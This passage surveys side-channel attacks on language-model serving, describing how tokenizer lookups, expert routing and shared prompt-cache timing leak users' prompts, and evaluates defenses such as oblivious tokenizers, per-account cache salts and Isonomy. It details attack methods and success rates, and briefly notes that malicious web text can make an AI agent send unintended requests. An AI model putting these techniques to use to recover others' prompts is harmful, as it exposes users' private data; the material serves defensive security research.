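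The attacker must first find out where each token is stored. For Llama 3.2, whose 128,256 tokens occupied 2,175 pages, this took about six hours of sending specially chosen prompts. The result stays valid until the program restarts, and until then the attacker needs to observe each prompt only once.

Hornetz and colleagues tried the attack on 500 one-sentence questions. They recovered 287 exactly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3, and the recovered text was on average 91.5% and 94.2% similar to the original. In a separate test with invented user profiles, they recovered complete credit card details in 79% and 94% of cases. The victim was a single-core virtual machine that both tokenized prompts and ran the model on its processor. Moving the model to a GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because tokenization would stay on the processor. A server that tokenizes many prompts at once would probably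 be harder to attack, since the host would have to work out which lookups belonged to which prompt.

### Expert routing

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 6 of 64 experts in a layer. During prefill, an attacker can see only how many of the prompt's tokens each expert processed. In 56.5% of cases, these counts were enough to identify which of 116 illnesses a short prompt mentioned. This rose to 99.9% when the prompt followed a template the attacker knew. During decode, the model processes one token at a time, so the attacker can see which experts process each token. From this, the researchers recovered more than 90% of the tokens in the model's answers.

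Those rates come from recording directly in the software which experts the model used. The side channels identified the experts used during decoding with 99.2% accuracy on a CPU and 94.3% on a GPU, so a real attacker would lose little accuracy. A model with only four large experts leaked much less. The illness guesses for short free-form prompts were right 9.5% of the time.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, used a stronger decoder and recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They assumed that the attacker already had a complete record of the routing. This model picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer and up to

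24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

of information per token. The choices are uneven, so the researchers put the real total at no more than 206 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. The attacker therefore has information to spare, which helps explain why adding errors to the record reduced the recovery rate but didn't stop the attack.

Large services have some protection because they process many requests together. If 100 users' tokens each go to 4 of 32 experts at random, the chance that a given expert gets none of them is (28/32)^100, or about one in 600,000, so almost every expert is busy in every step. An attacker can still try to measure how busy each expert is, but has to separate one user's token from 99 others.

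### Who could carry out these attacks

None of these attacks works for someone who can only send prompts to a hosted service. The table compares what each attack requires with the protections that separate ordinary cloud tenants.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What stands in the way in a cloud |
|---|---|---|
| *Spill The Beans* | A program on the victim's processor, with access to the same copy of the model file | Clouds no longer share memory pages between tenants |
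| *Detokenization Leaks* | A program on the same core, shared tokenizer code, and permission to send prompts to the victim's server | Separate cores or core scheduling, and no shared pages |
| *MoEcho* | A program on the same core, or access to GPU performance counters, and a shared model library | The same, and restrictions on the counters |
| *TDXRay* | Control of the host | Nothing, because the attacker is the provider or has taken over its hypervisor |

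The first three attacks mainly affect people who run models on their own computers, where a malicious app or plug-in can share a core with the model. *TDXRay* concerns hosted services that promise to keep prompts secret from whoever runs the machine. The paper demonstrates its attack on real TDX hardware, but in the laboratory.

### Data-oblivious machine learning

Ohrimenko and colleagues had already considered an attacker who controls the host in *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016). In their scenario, several organizations, such as hospitals, train a model on their combined data inside SGX, an earlier Intel technology for protecting programs from the host. The host can't read the data but can see which memory addresses the program uses.

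Ohrimenko and colleagues used three main techniques to rewrite five machine-learning methods to be data-oblivious. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) defines a method as data-oblivious if any two inputs of the same length produce memory accesses that an observer can't tell apart.

**Scanning.** As in constant-time code, the program reads a whole table to fetch one row.

An oblivious sorting program makes the same comparisons every time, whereas an ordinary one decides what to compare next from the results so far. To sort four numbers, an oblivious program can compare positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. After each comparison, it writes both numbers back, whether or not it has swapped them. Starting with 7, 2, 9, 4, the list becomes 2, 7, 4, 9 after two comparisons and 2, 4, 7, 9 after the last.

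Sorting reduces the computation needed to look up many rows at once. The program puts the requests and the table rows in one list and sorts it by row number, which places each request next to the matching row. It then copies the row data into the requests in one pass and sorts the requests back into their original order.

**Padding.** The program adds dummy work so that short inputs take as many steps as long ones.

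The slowdown from protection depended on how much a method's memory accesses varied without it. A protected neural network took about 3% longer than an unprotected one, because it consisted mostly of fixed matrix operations. Decision trees, which follow a different path for each input, took about 31 times as long with protection. Matrix factorization, a method for recommending products, took about 115 times as long.

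### Scanning an embedding table

Take an embedding table with 100,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, each stored in two bytes. An ordinary lookup reads one row, or 8,192 bytes. An oblivious scan reads

100,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.82 gigabytes,

which is 100,000 times as much. But to generate one token, a model with eight billion weights already has to read about 16 gigabytes. The scan adds about 5%. On a GPU that reads three terabytes a second, it takes 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 for the rest of the pass.

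The scan is also ordinary work for a GPU. It gives the same result as multiplying the table by a list with a 1 in the token's position and zeros everywhere else, and the model's final scoring step already does a multiplication of this size. If the service processes many tokens together, it can read the table once for all of them.

The scan's relative overhead is higher for small models, at about 20% for a model with a billion weights and rows half as long. Researchers have also replaced the table with a small network that calculates each row from the token number, so there is no lookup to hide.

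### Oblivious tokenizers

Scanning works much less well for tokenization. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted about 15.5 lookups per token for Llama-3.1, in tables with about 408,000 entries. At 16 bytes per entry, scanning the tables for every lookup means reading about 100 megabytes per token. A 10,000-token prompt would therefore require reading about a terabyte, which takes about 20 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second. The GPU in their tests processed such a prompt in about 0.4 seconds. The tokenizer can't combine its lookups into one scan, because the result of each merge determines which pieces it looks up next.

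Oblivious RAM hides which entry a program reads without scanning the whole table. Hornetz and colleagues tried a lookup table based on this idea and found it 53 to 369 times slower than an ordinary one. They still considered the overhead acceptable for short prompts, because each lookup took only microseconds. Lee and colleagues called the approach impractical. In their tests, even a faster version made tokenization 19.3 times slower and roughly tripled the average time to first token.

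The difference depends largely on prompt length. If a lookup takes five microseconds, a 50-token question needs about four milliseconds of lookups, which nobody would notice. A 10,000-token document needs 0.78 seconds, almost twice as long as the GPU's work takes.

*OTRO* uses an older form of oblivious RAM that keeps the table in a secret random order. The first time the tokenizer needs an entry, it reads the entry from the table and saves a copy in a short list. If it needs the entry again, it uses the copy and reads an unused dummy entry from the table. The tokenizer scans the whole list on every lookup, so an observer always sees the same scan followed by one read from a new, random position.

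After a fixed number of reads, the program has to reshuffle the table. The basic method made tokenization 3.6 times slower without this reshuffling and 114 times slower with it. Because a tokenizer's tables never change, Lee and colleagues keep 26 to 40 copies, each in a different order. While the tokenizer uses one copy, the processor shuffles others in the background. The GPU also starts work on the first part of a prompt while the processor tokenizes the rest.

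With protection, the time to first token was about twice as long for prompts of 2,000 words. For 100,000 words, three of the four models were 2% to 4% faster with protection than without. The speedup came from overlapping tokenization with GPU work. The unprotected system finished tokenizing before starting the GPU, and it would presumably gain from the same overlap. The fourth model, Gemma-3 4B, remained 1.4 to 1.9 times slower on long prompts because it processed them too quickly to hide the time spent shuffling. The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory.

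Protecting the text output is easier because the model generates only one token every few tens of milliseconds. An oblivious lookup for each token added less than 1% to the time between tokens.

### Routing and skipped work

A service can protect the embedding table, the tokenizer and the text output without changing the model, and can make sampling do the same work for every token by always processing every score. Expert routing is harder to protect because it saves computation by running only some of the experts, chosen separately for each token. To hide the choice completely, the model would have to run every expert on every token and discard most of the results, which would take eight times as much expert computation for gpt-oss-20b and almost 11 times as much for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

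A method that needs less computation is to give every expert the same number of places in each batch and fill the empty ones with dummy tokens. Oblivious sorting can then deliver the tokens without revealing which expert each one goes to. But if an expert has 10 places and 14 tokens need it, the model must either drop four tokens, which changes the answer, or reserve more places, which wastes more computation. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest balanced workloads, dummy computation and random changes to the routing, but didn't measure the overhead. Their simplest suggestion, which adds almost no overhead, is to protect any stored record of expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

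Other methods that skip work pose the same problem. An operator can turn off speculative decoding, but loses its speedup. Qu and colleagues developed an oblivious method for training networks that activate only some of their neurons for each input. Their method was 13 to 470 times faster than a version built on general-purpose oblivious RAM. That comparison doesn't show how much slower the method is than unprotected training, and they didn't test it on language-model inference.

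### Length

Even if a system hides every table lookup, an observer can still see the length of the text. Lee and colleagues calculated what an observer could learn about a prompt drawn from a known collection of 20,000. Identifying one takes 14.3 bits, and its length in bytes provides 8.75, which leaves about 47 candidates on average. The number of lookups would narrow these to about three, so *OTRO* adds dummy lookups to hide the exact number. Real prompts don't come from a list of 20,000, so length would identify them far less often.

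The length of an answer can also leak information. Adiletta and Sunar describe earlier work that used response times to estimate the number of output tokens, then used that number to estimate the target language of a translation. This attack works over a network, so it applies to hosted services too.

If answers average 300 tokens and the limit is 4,000, padding every answer to the maximum length would make the service generate about 13 times as many tokens. Rounding each answer up to the next multiple of 100 adds only about 50 tokens on average, or 17%. An observer then sees one of 40 possible lengths instead of 4,000, and so learns at most 5.3 bits from the length instead of 12.

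The resources needed to hide when an answer ends also depend on what an observer can see. The service can send dummy data after the answer if the observer sees only encrypted network traffic, and this uses bandwidth but no GPU time. It has to keep running the model if the observer can monitor the GPU or its host.

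## Shared prompt caches and the attempts to hide their timing

Prefix caching can leak more than a prompt's length. A service that has already processed a text responds faster to the next prompt that begins with it, so a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. An attacker needs only an ordinary account and a clock with millisecond resolution to exploit a shared prompt cache. Page deduplication had the same weakness, but an attacker had to run code on the victim's machine to exploit it.

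### How a fast response reveals a prompt

vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, stores the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, explain that the engine identifies each block by a hash of its own tokens and the previous block's hash. Two prompts therefore share blocks only up to the first block in which they differ. If a 1,040-token prompt matches an earlier one for its first 1,030 tokens, the engine reuses 64 blocks, or 1,024 tokens, and computes the last 16. On their test GPU, an NVIDIA L40S running a model with eight billion weights, a 1,024-token hit saved about 68 milliseconds and a 4,096-token hit about 300.

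To test a guess, the attacker sends the suspected text and times the first token. That request puts the text in the cache, so until the service evicts it, later attempts are fast whether or not the guess was right. The attacker therefore can't average many measurements of one secret the way Brumley and Boneh did.

PromptPeek, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented in *I Know What You Asked* (2025), recovers an unknown prompt one token at a time. The attacker uses their own language model to predict likely next tokens and sends a request for each, surrounded by filler requests. The researchers' test server ran SGLang, another serving engine, which gave priority to waiting requests with the longest match in the cache. The correct guess matched one more token than the others, so its response came back before theirs, and the attacker could identify it from the order of the responses alone.

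On a server with one GPU, the attack recovered all or part of the victim's input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the template the victim had filled in, and in 95% when the attacker knew nothing in advance. In one example, 60 requests revealed a person's gender, age, weight and height. The attack depends on the scheduling rule. By 2026, SGLang served requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal the attack uses but not the difference in response time.

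*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested commercial services in September and October 2024. The researchers sent prompts from one account, repeated them from another, and compared the response times with those of new prompts. They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers and cache sharing between users at 7. At OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, they found sharing only in an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

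### A separate cache for each account

Providers responded much as VMware did to Flush+Reload, when it stopped merging pages between virtual machines but still merged them within each one. A vLLM operator can add a salt, an extra value included in the first block's hash. Every later hash depends on the first, so accounts with different salts never share a block, even if their prompts are identical. Unlike a hardware partition, a salt doesn't reserve memory, so one account's prompts can still push another's out of the cache.

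Providers differ in how widely they share prompt caches. OpenAI doesn't share them between organizations. Google Cloud limits the cache for Anthropic's Claude models to a single customer project. Anthropic's own service shares a cache only within a workspace, a subdivision of an organization, according to Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a third-party guide. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a default lifetime of five minutes for cache entries, restarted with each use, and a one-hour option at a higher price. A shorter lifetime leaves an attacker less time to test a guess.

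An attacker who shares an account with other users doesn't need to time responses. OpenAI reports how many tokens of each request came from the cache. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $8 for ordinary input. Anyone who can use the account and see these numbers can check whether another user recently sent a particular long text.

*Isonomy*, a second paper by Sun and Xiao, describes three ways an attacker can send requests from inside a victim's account. Resellers put many customers behind one account, thieves steal access keys, and malicious text on a web page can make an AI agent send requests its owner never intended. In a laboratory test, separate caches for each account gave no measurable protection against such an attacker.

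Separate caches also reduce reuse, because the service has to process a document again for every account that sends it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep one shared cache and hide the hits.

### Predictive mitigation

In 2010, Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed predictive mitigation, a general defense against timing leaks. The system holds each response until a scheduled time. As Sun and Xiao describe it, the schedule depends only on public information and on which earlier responses were late. If every response is ready on time, an observer sees only the schedule and learns nothing from it. When a response is late, the system switches to a slower schedule.

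Suppose the system starts with a delay of 100 milliseconds and doubles it each time a response isn't ready by then. Seven doublings bring the delay to 12.8 seconds, so if no response takes longer than that, the delay changes at most seven times. Someone who observes 1,000 responses learns only when those changes happened, which is less than 60 bits of information, however much the true times varied. But in this simple version, a single ten-second response makes every later one take 12.8 seconds.

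A limit on total leakage doesn't protect a prompt cache well, because whether a text is cached is a single bit. Sun and Xiao show that, for a single guess, the attacker's advantage is at most the chance of missing a scheduled time when the text is cached plus the chance of missing one when it isn't. The schedule must therefore be slow enough that missed times are rare in both cases.

They applied the method to recorded response times, using a predictor that knew exactly what the attacker would send. On an otherwise idle server, the method kept the advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. But responses that used the cache arrived 10 to 12 milliseconds later on average than they would have with separate caches, so users would have been better off without sharing. With other traffic on the server, the method met the 0.1 target in only two of eight tests and added more than half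 a second of delay in both.

### Where the saved time goes

A simpler defense delays only the responses that use the cache, until they would have been ready without the cache. *Where the Savings Go* shows why this fails when the attacker has other requests in the same queue.

A serving engine processes a limited number of tokens in each step, 2,048 by default on the test GPU, and starts the next step immediately if any requests are waiting. When a cache hit shortens the work for one request, every request queued behind it moves up by the time saved. In the experiment, a 1,024-token hit removed 68 milliseconds of work, and each of the 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Together, those 16 requests waited about 1.1 seconds less, although the GPU saved the 68 milliseconds only once.

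An attacker can therefore send a guess followed by other short requests, which Sun and Xiao call listeners, and time only the listeners. Delaying the response to the guess doesn't change the listeners' timing.

The steps can also magnify the small amount of time a cache hit saves. Suppose a step holds 2,000 tokens. The attacker sends 16 tokens of guessed text followed by 100 new tokens, then a listener of 1,900 tokens. If the guessed text is in the cache, the remaining 2,000 tokens fit in one step. If it isn't, there are 2,016 tokens to process, and the listener's last 16 have to wait for the next step, so its response arrives a whole step later.

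On the test GPU, a 16-token hit changed the listeners' response times by 156 to 162 milliseconds in this way. Those times revealed the hit with an advantage of 0.987, where 0 is chance and 1 is certainty. The response time of the guess itself gave an advantage of only 0.07.

The attack also worked on a server handling other users' traffic, which the researchers simulated by replaying a public record of requests to Azure. When the server ran at up to half its capacity, they could tell whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache with an advantage of 0.98 or more. Testing each guess took 20 to 176 requests. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had sometimes already evicted the victim's text.

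The attack can only confirm guesses about a prompt, so its value depends on how good the guesses are. If one guess in 100 is in the cache, the measured error rates imply that a positive result is correct at least 62% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum falls to 14%. In a more realistic test, a victim asked questions through a program that added relevant Wikipedia passages to each prompt. In 85% to 97% of cases, the attacker identified which of four passages the program had ranked first, compared with 25% by chance, although the attacker knew when the victim would ask.

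Random delays must be long to hide a cache hit from several listeners, because each listener provides another measurement. An attacker with 16 listeners can average out much of the noise in a single attempt. To reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1, the delays had to average 9 to 16 times the shift that the hit caused. For a shift of 69 milliseconds, that is an average delay of about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds on every response, far longer than the time the cache saves. Random noise of 20 milliseconds, which *Governing the KV Cache* found sufficient in a simulation, left the advantage above 0.98 against listeners behind a 1,024-token hit.

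### A limit on what tenants can gain

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to any defense. A tenant benefits from a shared cache only through effects they can observe, such as a faster response or a lower bill. An attacker with an ordinary account can observe the same kinds of effects and use them as a signal.

Let ε be the largest advantage that the provider allows an attacker, and k the number of other accounts that share content. Let R be the range of the benefit. For example, if a request times out after two seconds, sharing can't change its average waiting time by more than two seconds. Then

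average gain ≤ R × k × ε.

The proof replaces the shared text with random text, one account at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of anything the tenant might observe by at most ε. After k replacements, no shared text is left, so sharing changes that probability by at most k × ε.

With a two-second timeout, one other account and an allowed advantage of 0.01, the tenant gains at most 20 milliseconds on average, less than a third of what a 1,024-token cache hit saves. If the provider allows no leakage, tenants gain nothing from one another's text. The theorem covers tenants who stay within ordinary rate limits.

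The provider can still benefit from sharing the cache between accounts. It can skip work whose results are already in the cache, calculate when each response would have been ready without sharing, and hold the response until then. The GPU is idle in between, which can save energy but doesn't let it serve more requests.

Even this wastes some time, because the provider knows only approximately how long the skipped work would have taken and has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a fully loaded server, these margins would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds. They recommend that providers who need isolation use a separate salt for each group of users who trust each other.

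### Load visibility

The listener attack works only if the listeners wait in the same queue as the guess. In *Isonomy*, also from November 2026, Sun and Xiao tested whether requests to commercial services affect one another in this way.

They define load visibility as the advantage a listener has, using other requests, in detecting whether a particular request is present at all. The listener's advantage in telling a cache hit from a miss is at most the request's load visibility when it hits plus its load visibility when it misses. If both are close to zero, listeners learn almost nothing, and the provider needs to hide only the timing of the request that uses the cache. Anyone can estimate load visibility from outside by sending their own requests, even before the service shares its cache.

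In the main tests on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a short request could be used to detect a long prompt sent just before it with an advantage of at most 0.037. The long prompts had about 98,000 to 131,000 tokens, so they created more work than the cache hits in question would save. If a hit is no easier to detect than the long prompt, doubling the bound gives a maximum advantage of 0.074 for detecting a hit with such a request.

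Some gateways send prompts with the same beginning to the same instance, so the researchers also gave the long request and its listeners a shared cached beginning. They again found no effect beyond noise, but with only about 200 trials per service, the upper bound was as high as 0.138.

An attacker can also combine several listeners. With 16 at once, the upper bounds were 0.11 to 0.17 in the first tests and 0.05 to 0.06 in larger repeats, two of which used shorter prompts. The tests covered one smaller model from each company and were not timed to catch unusually quiet periods. A model with few users may run on fewer instances, which would make two requests more likely to meet in a queue.

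### How Isonomy hides a hit

Isonomy keeps one cache for all accounts but by default hides every hit on text from another request, even within an account. Customers can put requests into groups that share openly. For each hidden hit, the system works out when the request would have been ready without it. Sun and Xiao call this imaginary version of the request its miss twin. In Isonomy's faster mode, the process has four steps:

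1. The gateway chooses the instance where the twin would have run, ignoring any cached text that the request isn't allowed to know about.
2. It can send the real request to a different instance that has the text in its cache.
3. It predicts when the twin would have finished, based on the queue at the twin's instance and a formula for how long each step takes.
4. It holds the first token until a random time close to that prediction. Requests without a hit go through the same procedure but are rarely early enough to wait long.

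This is a form of predictive mitigation with a separate schedule for each request, so one slow response doesn't delay all the later ones. In a test on two instances, the system delayed responses with a cache hit by 340 milliseconds on average and other responses by 19 milliseconds. The bill and the reported number of cached tokens are also based on the twin, so a customer pays as if the hidden hit had not happened.

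The first step is necessary because a hit can change where a request runs. On eight instances, 78% of the tokens served from the cache belonged to requests that ran on a different instance from their twin. The researchers also tested a version that timed the twin on the real request's instance instead. Against this version, attackers detected hits with an estimated advantage of about 0.4 when a second instance had just rejoined the service. When the twin was timed on the correct instance, they detected nothing beyond noise.

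Holding a finished response uses no GPU time, so the GPU can work on other requests. The table shows how much work two fully loaded instances completed, as a share of what they completed with an unprotected shared cache.

| | Accounts mostly reuse their own text | Accounts often use the same documents |
|---|---|---|
| Isonomy | 0.984 | 0.977 |
| Separate cache for each account | 0.945 | 0.802 |
| No reuse | 0.381 | 0.434 |

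Isonomy therefore lost less throughput than separate caches and also protected users within an account. The requests were synthetic, and the advantage over separate caches depends heavily on how much text accounts have in common. A second mode reserves time for the twin's work and fills it with other requests where possible. This mode doesn't have to predict when the twin would finish, but it completed only about half as much work as unprotected sharing on these two sets of requests.

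An attacker who timed their own guesses had an estimated advantage of at most 0.07 against Isonomy, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The 0.07 comes from a test of 16,384-token hits on eight instances with only 229 guesses per case, so the true value could be as high as 0.175. A test of 7,168-token hits was more precise, with more than 7,000 guesses per case and an upper bound of 0.019. But those shorter hits were harder to detect even without protection, when the attacker's advantage was only 0.17.

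Two other defenses, CacheSolidarity and Mirage, restrict or delay later uses of a shared text but leave the first one unprotected. When Sun and Xiao tested them on two instances, the first guess revealed 7,168-token hits almost as well as with no defense. Protecting only later guesses helps little, because the attacker's first guess puts the text in the cache, so a later hit doesn't show that someone else used it.

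### How the two results fit together

At first sight, Isonomy seems to get around the limit proved in *Where the Savings Go*, because tenants benefit from a shared cache while attackers learn almost nothing. But the limit on a tenant's gain grows with the number of accounts that share content. On one instance, a few requests behind a hit receive the whole saving, so each can detect it. On a large service, one hit may change a particular stranger's waiting time too little or too rarely to detect, while thousands of hits still shorten the queues. If 1,000 accounts share content and the allowed advantage is 0.0005, the limit with a two-second timeout is

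2 seconds × 1,000 × 0.0005 = 1 second,

which leaves room for a substantial gain.

The listener attack assumes that the guess reaches an instance with the victim's text in its cache, that the listeners queue behind the guess, and that few other requests arrive between them. With four instances, the attack still worked when the router sent matching prompts to the same instance, with an advantage of 0.60 to 0.98. When the router ignored the cache, the advantage of a single guess for a 1,024-token text fell to between 0.02 and 0.11. The researchers did not try this attack on a commercial service.

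*Isonomy* assumes that attackers can't observe the load from other requests. It supports this with evidence from three large services but tests its defense on clusters of at most eight instances. Attackers could probably still detect hits on clusters that small, because the defense doesn't hide the time a hit saves for the requests queued behind it. The main security tests timed only the attackers' guesses, not the requests queued behind them.

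A company that runs a model on a few servers has a setup much like the one tested in the first paper, so it should give each group of users who trust each other a separate cache. A large provider could consider Isonomy if its own service passes the load test. It would have to repeat the test after changing how it routes requests, and test each model separately, because some may run on only a few instances.

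## Whether attackers have used side channels in real clouds

Researchers have stolen a private key on Google's cloud and a login token on Cloudflare's, but only from victims they had set up themselves. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, write that cloud providers still doubt that such attacks are practical, and especially that attackers can get onto a victim's machine and overcome the noise there.

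### Four levels of evidence

An attack can be a threat in principle without anyone having suffered from it. The evidence falls into four levels:

1. Researchers demonstrate the attack in a laboratory, where they control the machine, the attacker and the victim.
2. Researchers demonstrate it on a production cloud against their own accounts, ideally with the provider's permission.
3. Working exploit code circulates among people who did not develop it.
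4. Someone uses the attack to steal from a real victim.

New attacks usually start at the first level. In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan of MIT published Interrupt Injection, which gets around defenses against Spectre variant 2. According to The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack*, the attack read 5.47 bytes of kernel memory per second on an AMD machine with all of Linux's default defenses against that variant turned on. It found and read the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts. The Mior and Skyfall attacks on confidential virtual machines, both from November 2026, are also laboratory results.

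The best-documented cases at the second level are the attacks on Google Cloud Run, Google's virtual machines and Cloudflare Workers. The attack on virtual machines combined L1TF with a half gadget. *L1TF Reloaded* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google and Amazon gave explicit permission for this work and free use of their clouds. A Spectre exploit that leaked from a commercial product reached the third level.

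| Case | Level | Victim | What the case did not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt Injection, 2026 | 1 | A test machine | That the attack works on a commercial cloud |
| Cache attack on Google Cloud Run, 2024 | 2 | The researchers' own container | Recovery of a complete private key |
| L1TF attack on Google's virtual machines, 2025 | 2 | The researchers' own virtual machine | How to get onto a stranger's host |
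| Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers, 2026 | 2 | The researchers' own program | Theft of a secret that the researchers had not put there |
| Leaked Spectre exploit, 2021 | 3 | None known | That anyone used it in an attack |

None of these cases is a theft from a real victim.

### A Spectre exploit in circulation

Soon after researchers published Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018, security companies noticed a rise in files related to the two attacks on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploads with dozens of antivirus programs. According to The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online*, the files were harmless variations of the researchers' own demonstration code.

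On February 3, 2021, someone uploaded a more dangerous exploit, written for Linux. The French researcher Julien Voisin analyzed it in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021). On a vulnerable test machine, it read the system's password hashes within a couple of minutes. A Windows version had also appeared. No antivirus program on VirusTotal recognized the Linux exploit before Voisin wrote about it. Soon afterwards, 27 of 63 did, according to SecurityWeek's *Should You Be Concerned About the Recently Leaked Spectre Exploits?*.

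The files came from CANVAS, a product that security professionals use to test their clients' defenses by attacking them. Its maker, Immunity, had offered the Spectre exploit to customers since February 2018. The Record found that cracked copies of CANVAS had circulated in private Telegram channels since at least October 2020, so people who had not paid for the product had access to a working Spectre exploit for at least four months before Voisin's post. But there is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, and the person who uploaded it may have been a professional tester.

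The exploit also threatened cloud customers less than the headlines suggested. It attacked the kernel of the machine it ran on, so it could endanger containers that share a kernel but was not built to read a neighboring virtual machine. It supported only three families of Linux and probably depended on kernel code that developers had fixed in 2018. It also stopped if it detected SMAP, a processor feature that limits the kernel's access to ordinary programs' memory.

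### What catalogs and providers report

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. As of November 12, 2026, it included none of the three Transient Scheduler Attack flaws in AMD's Zen 5 processors, The Hacker News reported. AMD considers all three difficult to exploit, and Google rates the problem medium severity.

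Two of those flaws had been public for 16 months, so their absence from the catalog is some evidence that attackers hadn't used them. The third flaw's absence is weaker evidence, because it became public only that week and attackers had little time to use it.

A vulnerability needs an official identification number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to enter the catalog, according to eSecurity Planet's *MITRE, CISA Reveal Dangerous Hardware & Software Vulnerabilities*. Side channels can fail all three requirements. Prime+Probe exploits the normal behavior of a shared cache, which may not count as a vulnerability with its own number. Some leaks have no complete fix, and a theft that nobody notices produces no evidence of exploitation.

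Cloudflare found no signs that anyone had attacked Workers with Spectre in the three years before August 2026, but its detector may have missed attacks. In 2021, the researchers who designed the detector concluded that it protected customers as effectively as separate processes would against the attacks they had tested. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) cites that assessment and a false-alarm rate of 0.61%. The new attack stayed below the detector's threshold. An attacker who had found the same trick earlier could also have stayed below it, though Cloudflare may also have looked for other signs.

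False alarms make real attacks harder to find. If the 0.61% rate applied to 100,000 harmless programs, the detector would flag 610 of them. A few real attacks would be easy to miss among those unless someone investigated every alert.

### The case that the risk is small

Skeptics argue that attackers have easier ways to get the same data. They can log in with a stolen password, or download files from a storage folder that a customer left open by mistake, without sharing a machine with the victim or understanding its processor. Voisin made a similar point about the leaked exploit, telling SecurityWeek that "there are better ways to escalate privileges on Linux" and naming a recent flaw in sudo, a common administration tool.

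Moritz Lipp, one of the researchers who discovered Spectre, didn't expect the leak to make much difference. The exploit needed an old version of Linux, and capable attackers could already have built their own from the published demonstrations.

The attack on Google's virtual machines shows how much expertise a side channel can require. A hypervisor can misreport which processor a tenant is using, so the researchers identified it by measuring how much branch history the processor stored. More timing tests showed them which L1TF defenses were active. Google and Amazon run their own modified versions of Linux, so the team also had to compare leaked data with the same records on a standard system to find where each version stores them. Each successful run still took hours and yielded one key.

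Money is a smaller obstacle, since researchers spent less than $30 per data center to get onto victims' hosts on Cloud Run. Noise is also a smaller obstacle than it used to be. It complicated the cache attack on Cloud Run but had little effect on the L1TF attack.

The need for co-residency is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who will accept any victim, such as a criminal looking for any valuable key. Hertogh and colleagues assume an attacker who rents virtual machines without knowing who else is on the host. As part of the attack, the attacker lists the neighbors and the programs they run, then chooses a target. A spy who wants a particular company's data still has to find its host.

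### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Neither Google nor Amazon detected the L1TF attack, even though they had invited the researchers who carried it out. Their monitoring could also have missed an attack by a criminal.

How much a lack of reports reveals depends on how good the monitoring is. If a provider notices each attack with probability p, the chance that it notices none of n attacks is

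(1 − p)^n.

With p = 50%, five attacks would all go unnoticed only 3% of the time, so detecting none would be good evidence that attacks are rare. But with p = 5%, even 58 attacks would have about a 5% chance of all going unnoticed. The formula also assumes that each attack has an independent chance of being detected, but an attacker who finds a blind spot in a monitor can use it repeatedly.

Breach statistics can also miss side channels, because they can show that attackers often get in with stolen credentials but not always how they obtained them. Suppose a thief reads a server's access key through a shared cache and uses it to log in a week later. The victim's records would show a login with a valid key and no break-in on the server. An investigator would probably attribute the breach to a stolen credential, the category skeptics cite as an easier alternative to side channels.

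Thefts may also be rare because the defenses work. The L1TF attack had eight steps, from locating the half gadget to copying the web server's key. All eight succeeded on Google's cloud, but only the first four succeeded on AWS, because the hypervisor there couldn't reach other customers' memory. Turning off page deduplication likewise stopped Flush+Reload between tenants. If defenses like these explain the lack of reported thefts, a provider that dropped them because nobody seemed to be attacking would be exposed to the attacks they had been preventing.

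Hertogh and colleagues warn against concluding that Google and Amazon have poor security. They credit both companies for allowing the tests and think that customers face more risk at providers that keep their security closed to researchers. A provider may have no published attacks because its defenses are strong or because it has never let researchers test them.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

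The lack of reported thefts has three possible explanations: attackers prefer easier methods, defenses stop side-channel attacks, or thefts happen and nobody notices. Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish these explanations.

A provider could hire a team to attack its own decoy tenants without warning the staff who monitor the cloud. The share of these attacks that the staff noticed would be an estimate of p in the formula above. If they caught nine in ten, detecting no real attacks of that kind would be strong evidence that such attacks are rare.

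Decoy keys could reveal thefts that monitoring misses. A customer could keep a unique access key in a virtual machine's memory and never use it. Any later attempt to log in with that key would show that someone had stolen it, either from the machine or from whoever set it up. Investigators would still have to rule out an ordinary break-in before concluding that the thief used a side channel.

Comparing clouds could distinguish between the other two explanations. If defenses are stopping attackers, thefts should appear first at providers that still run vulnerable processors without the recommended protections. If careful monitoring found no thefts there either, the better explanation would be that attackers prefer easier methods.

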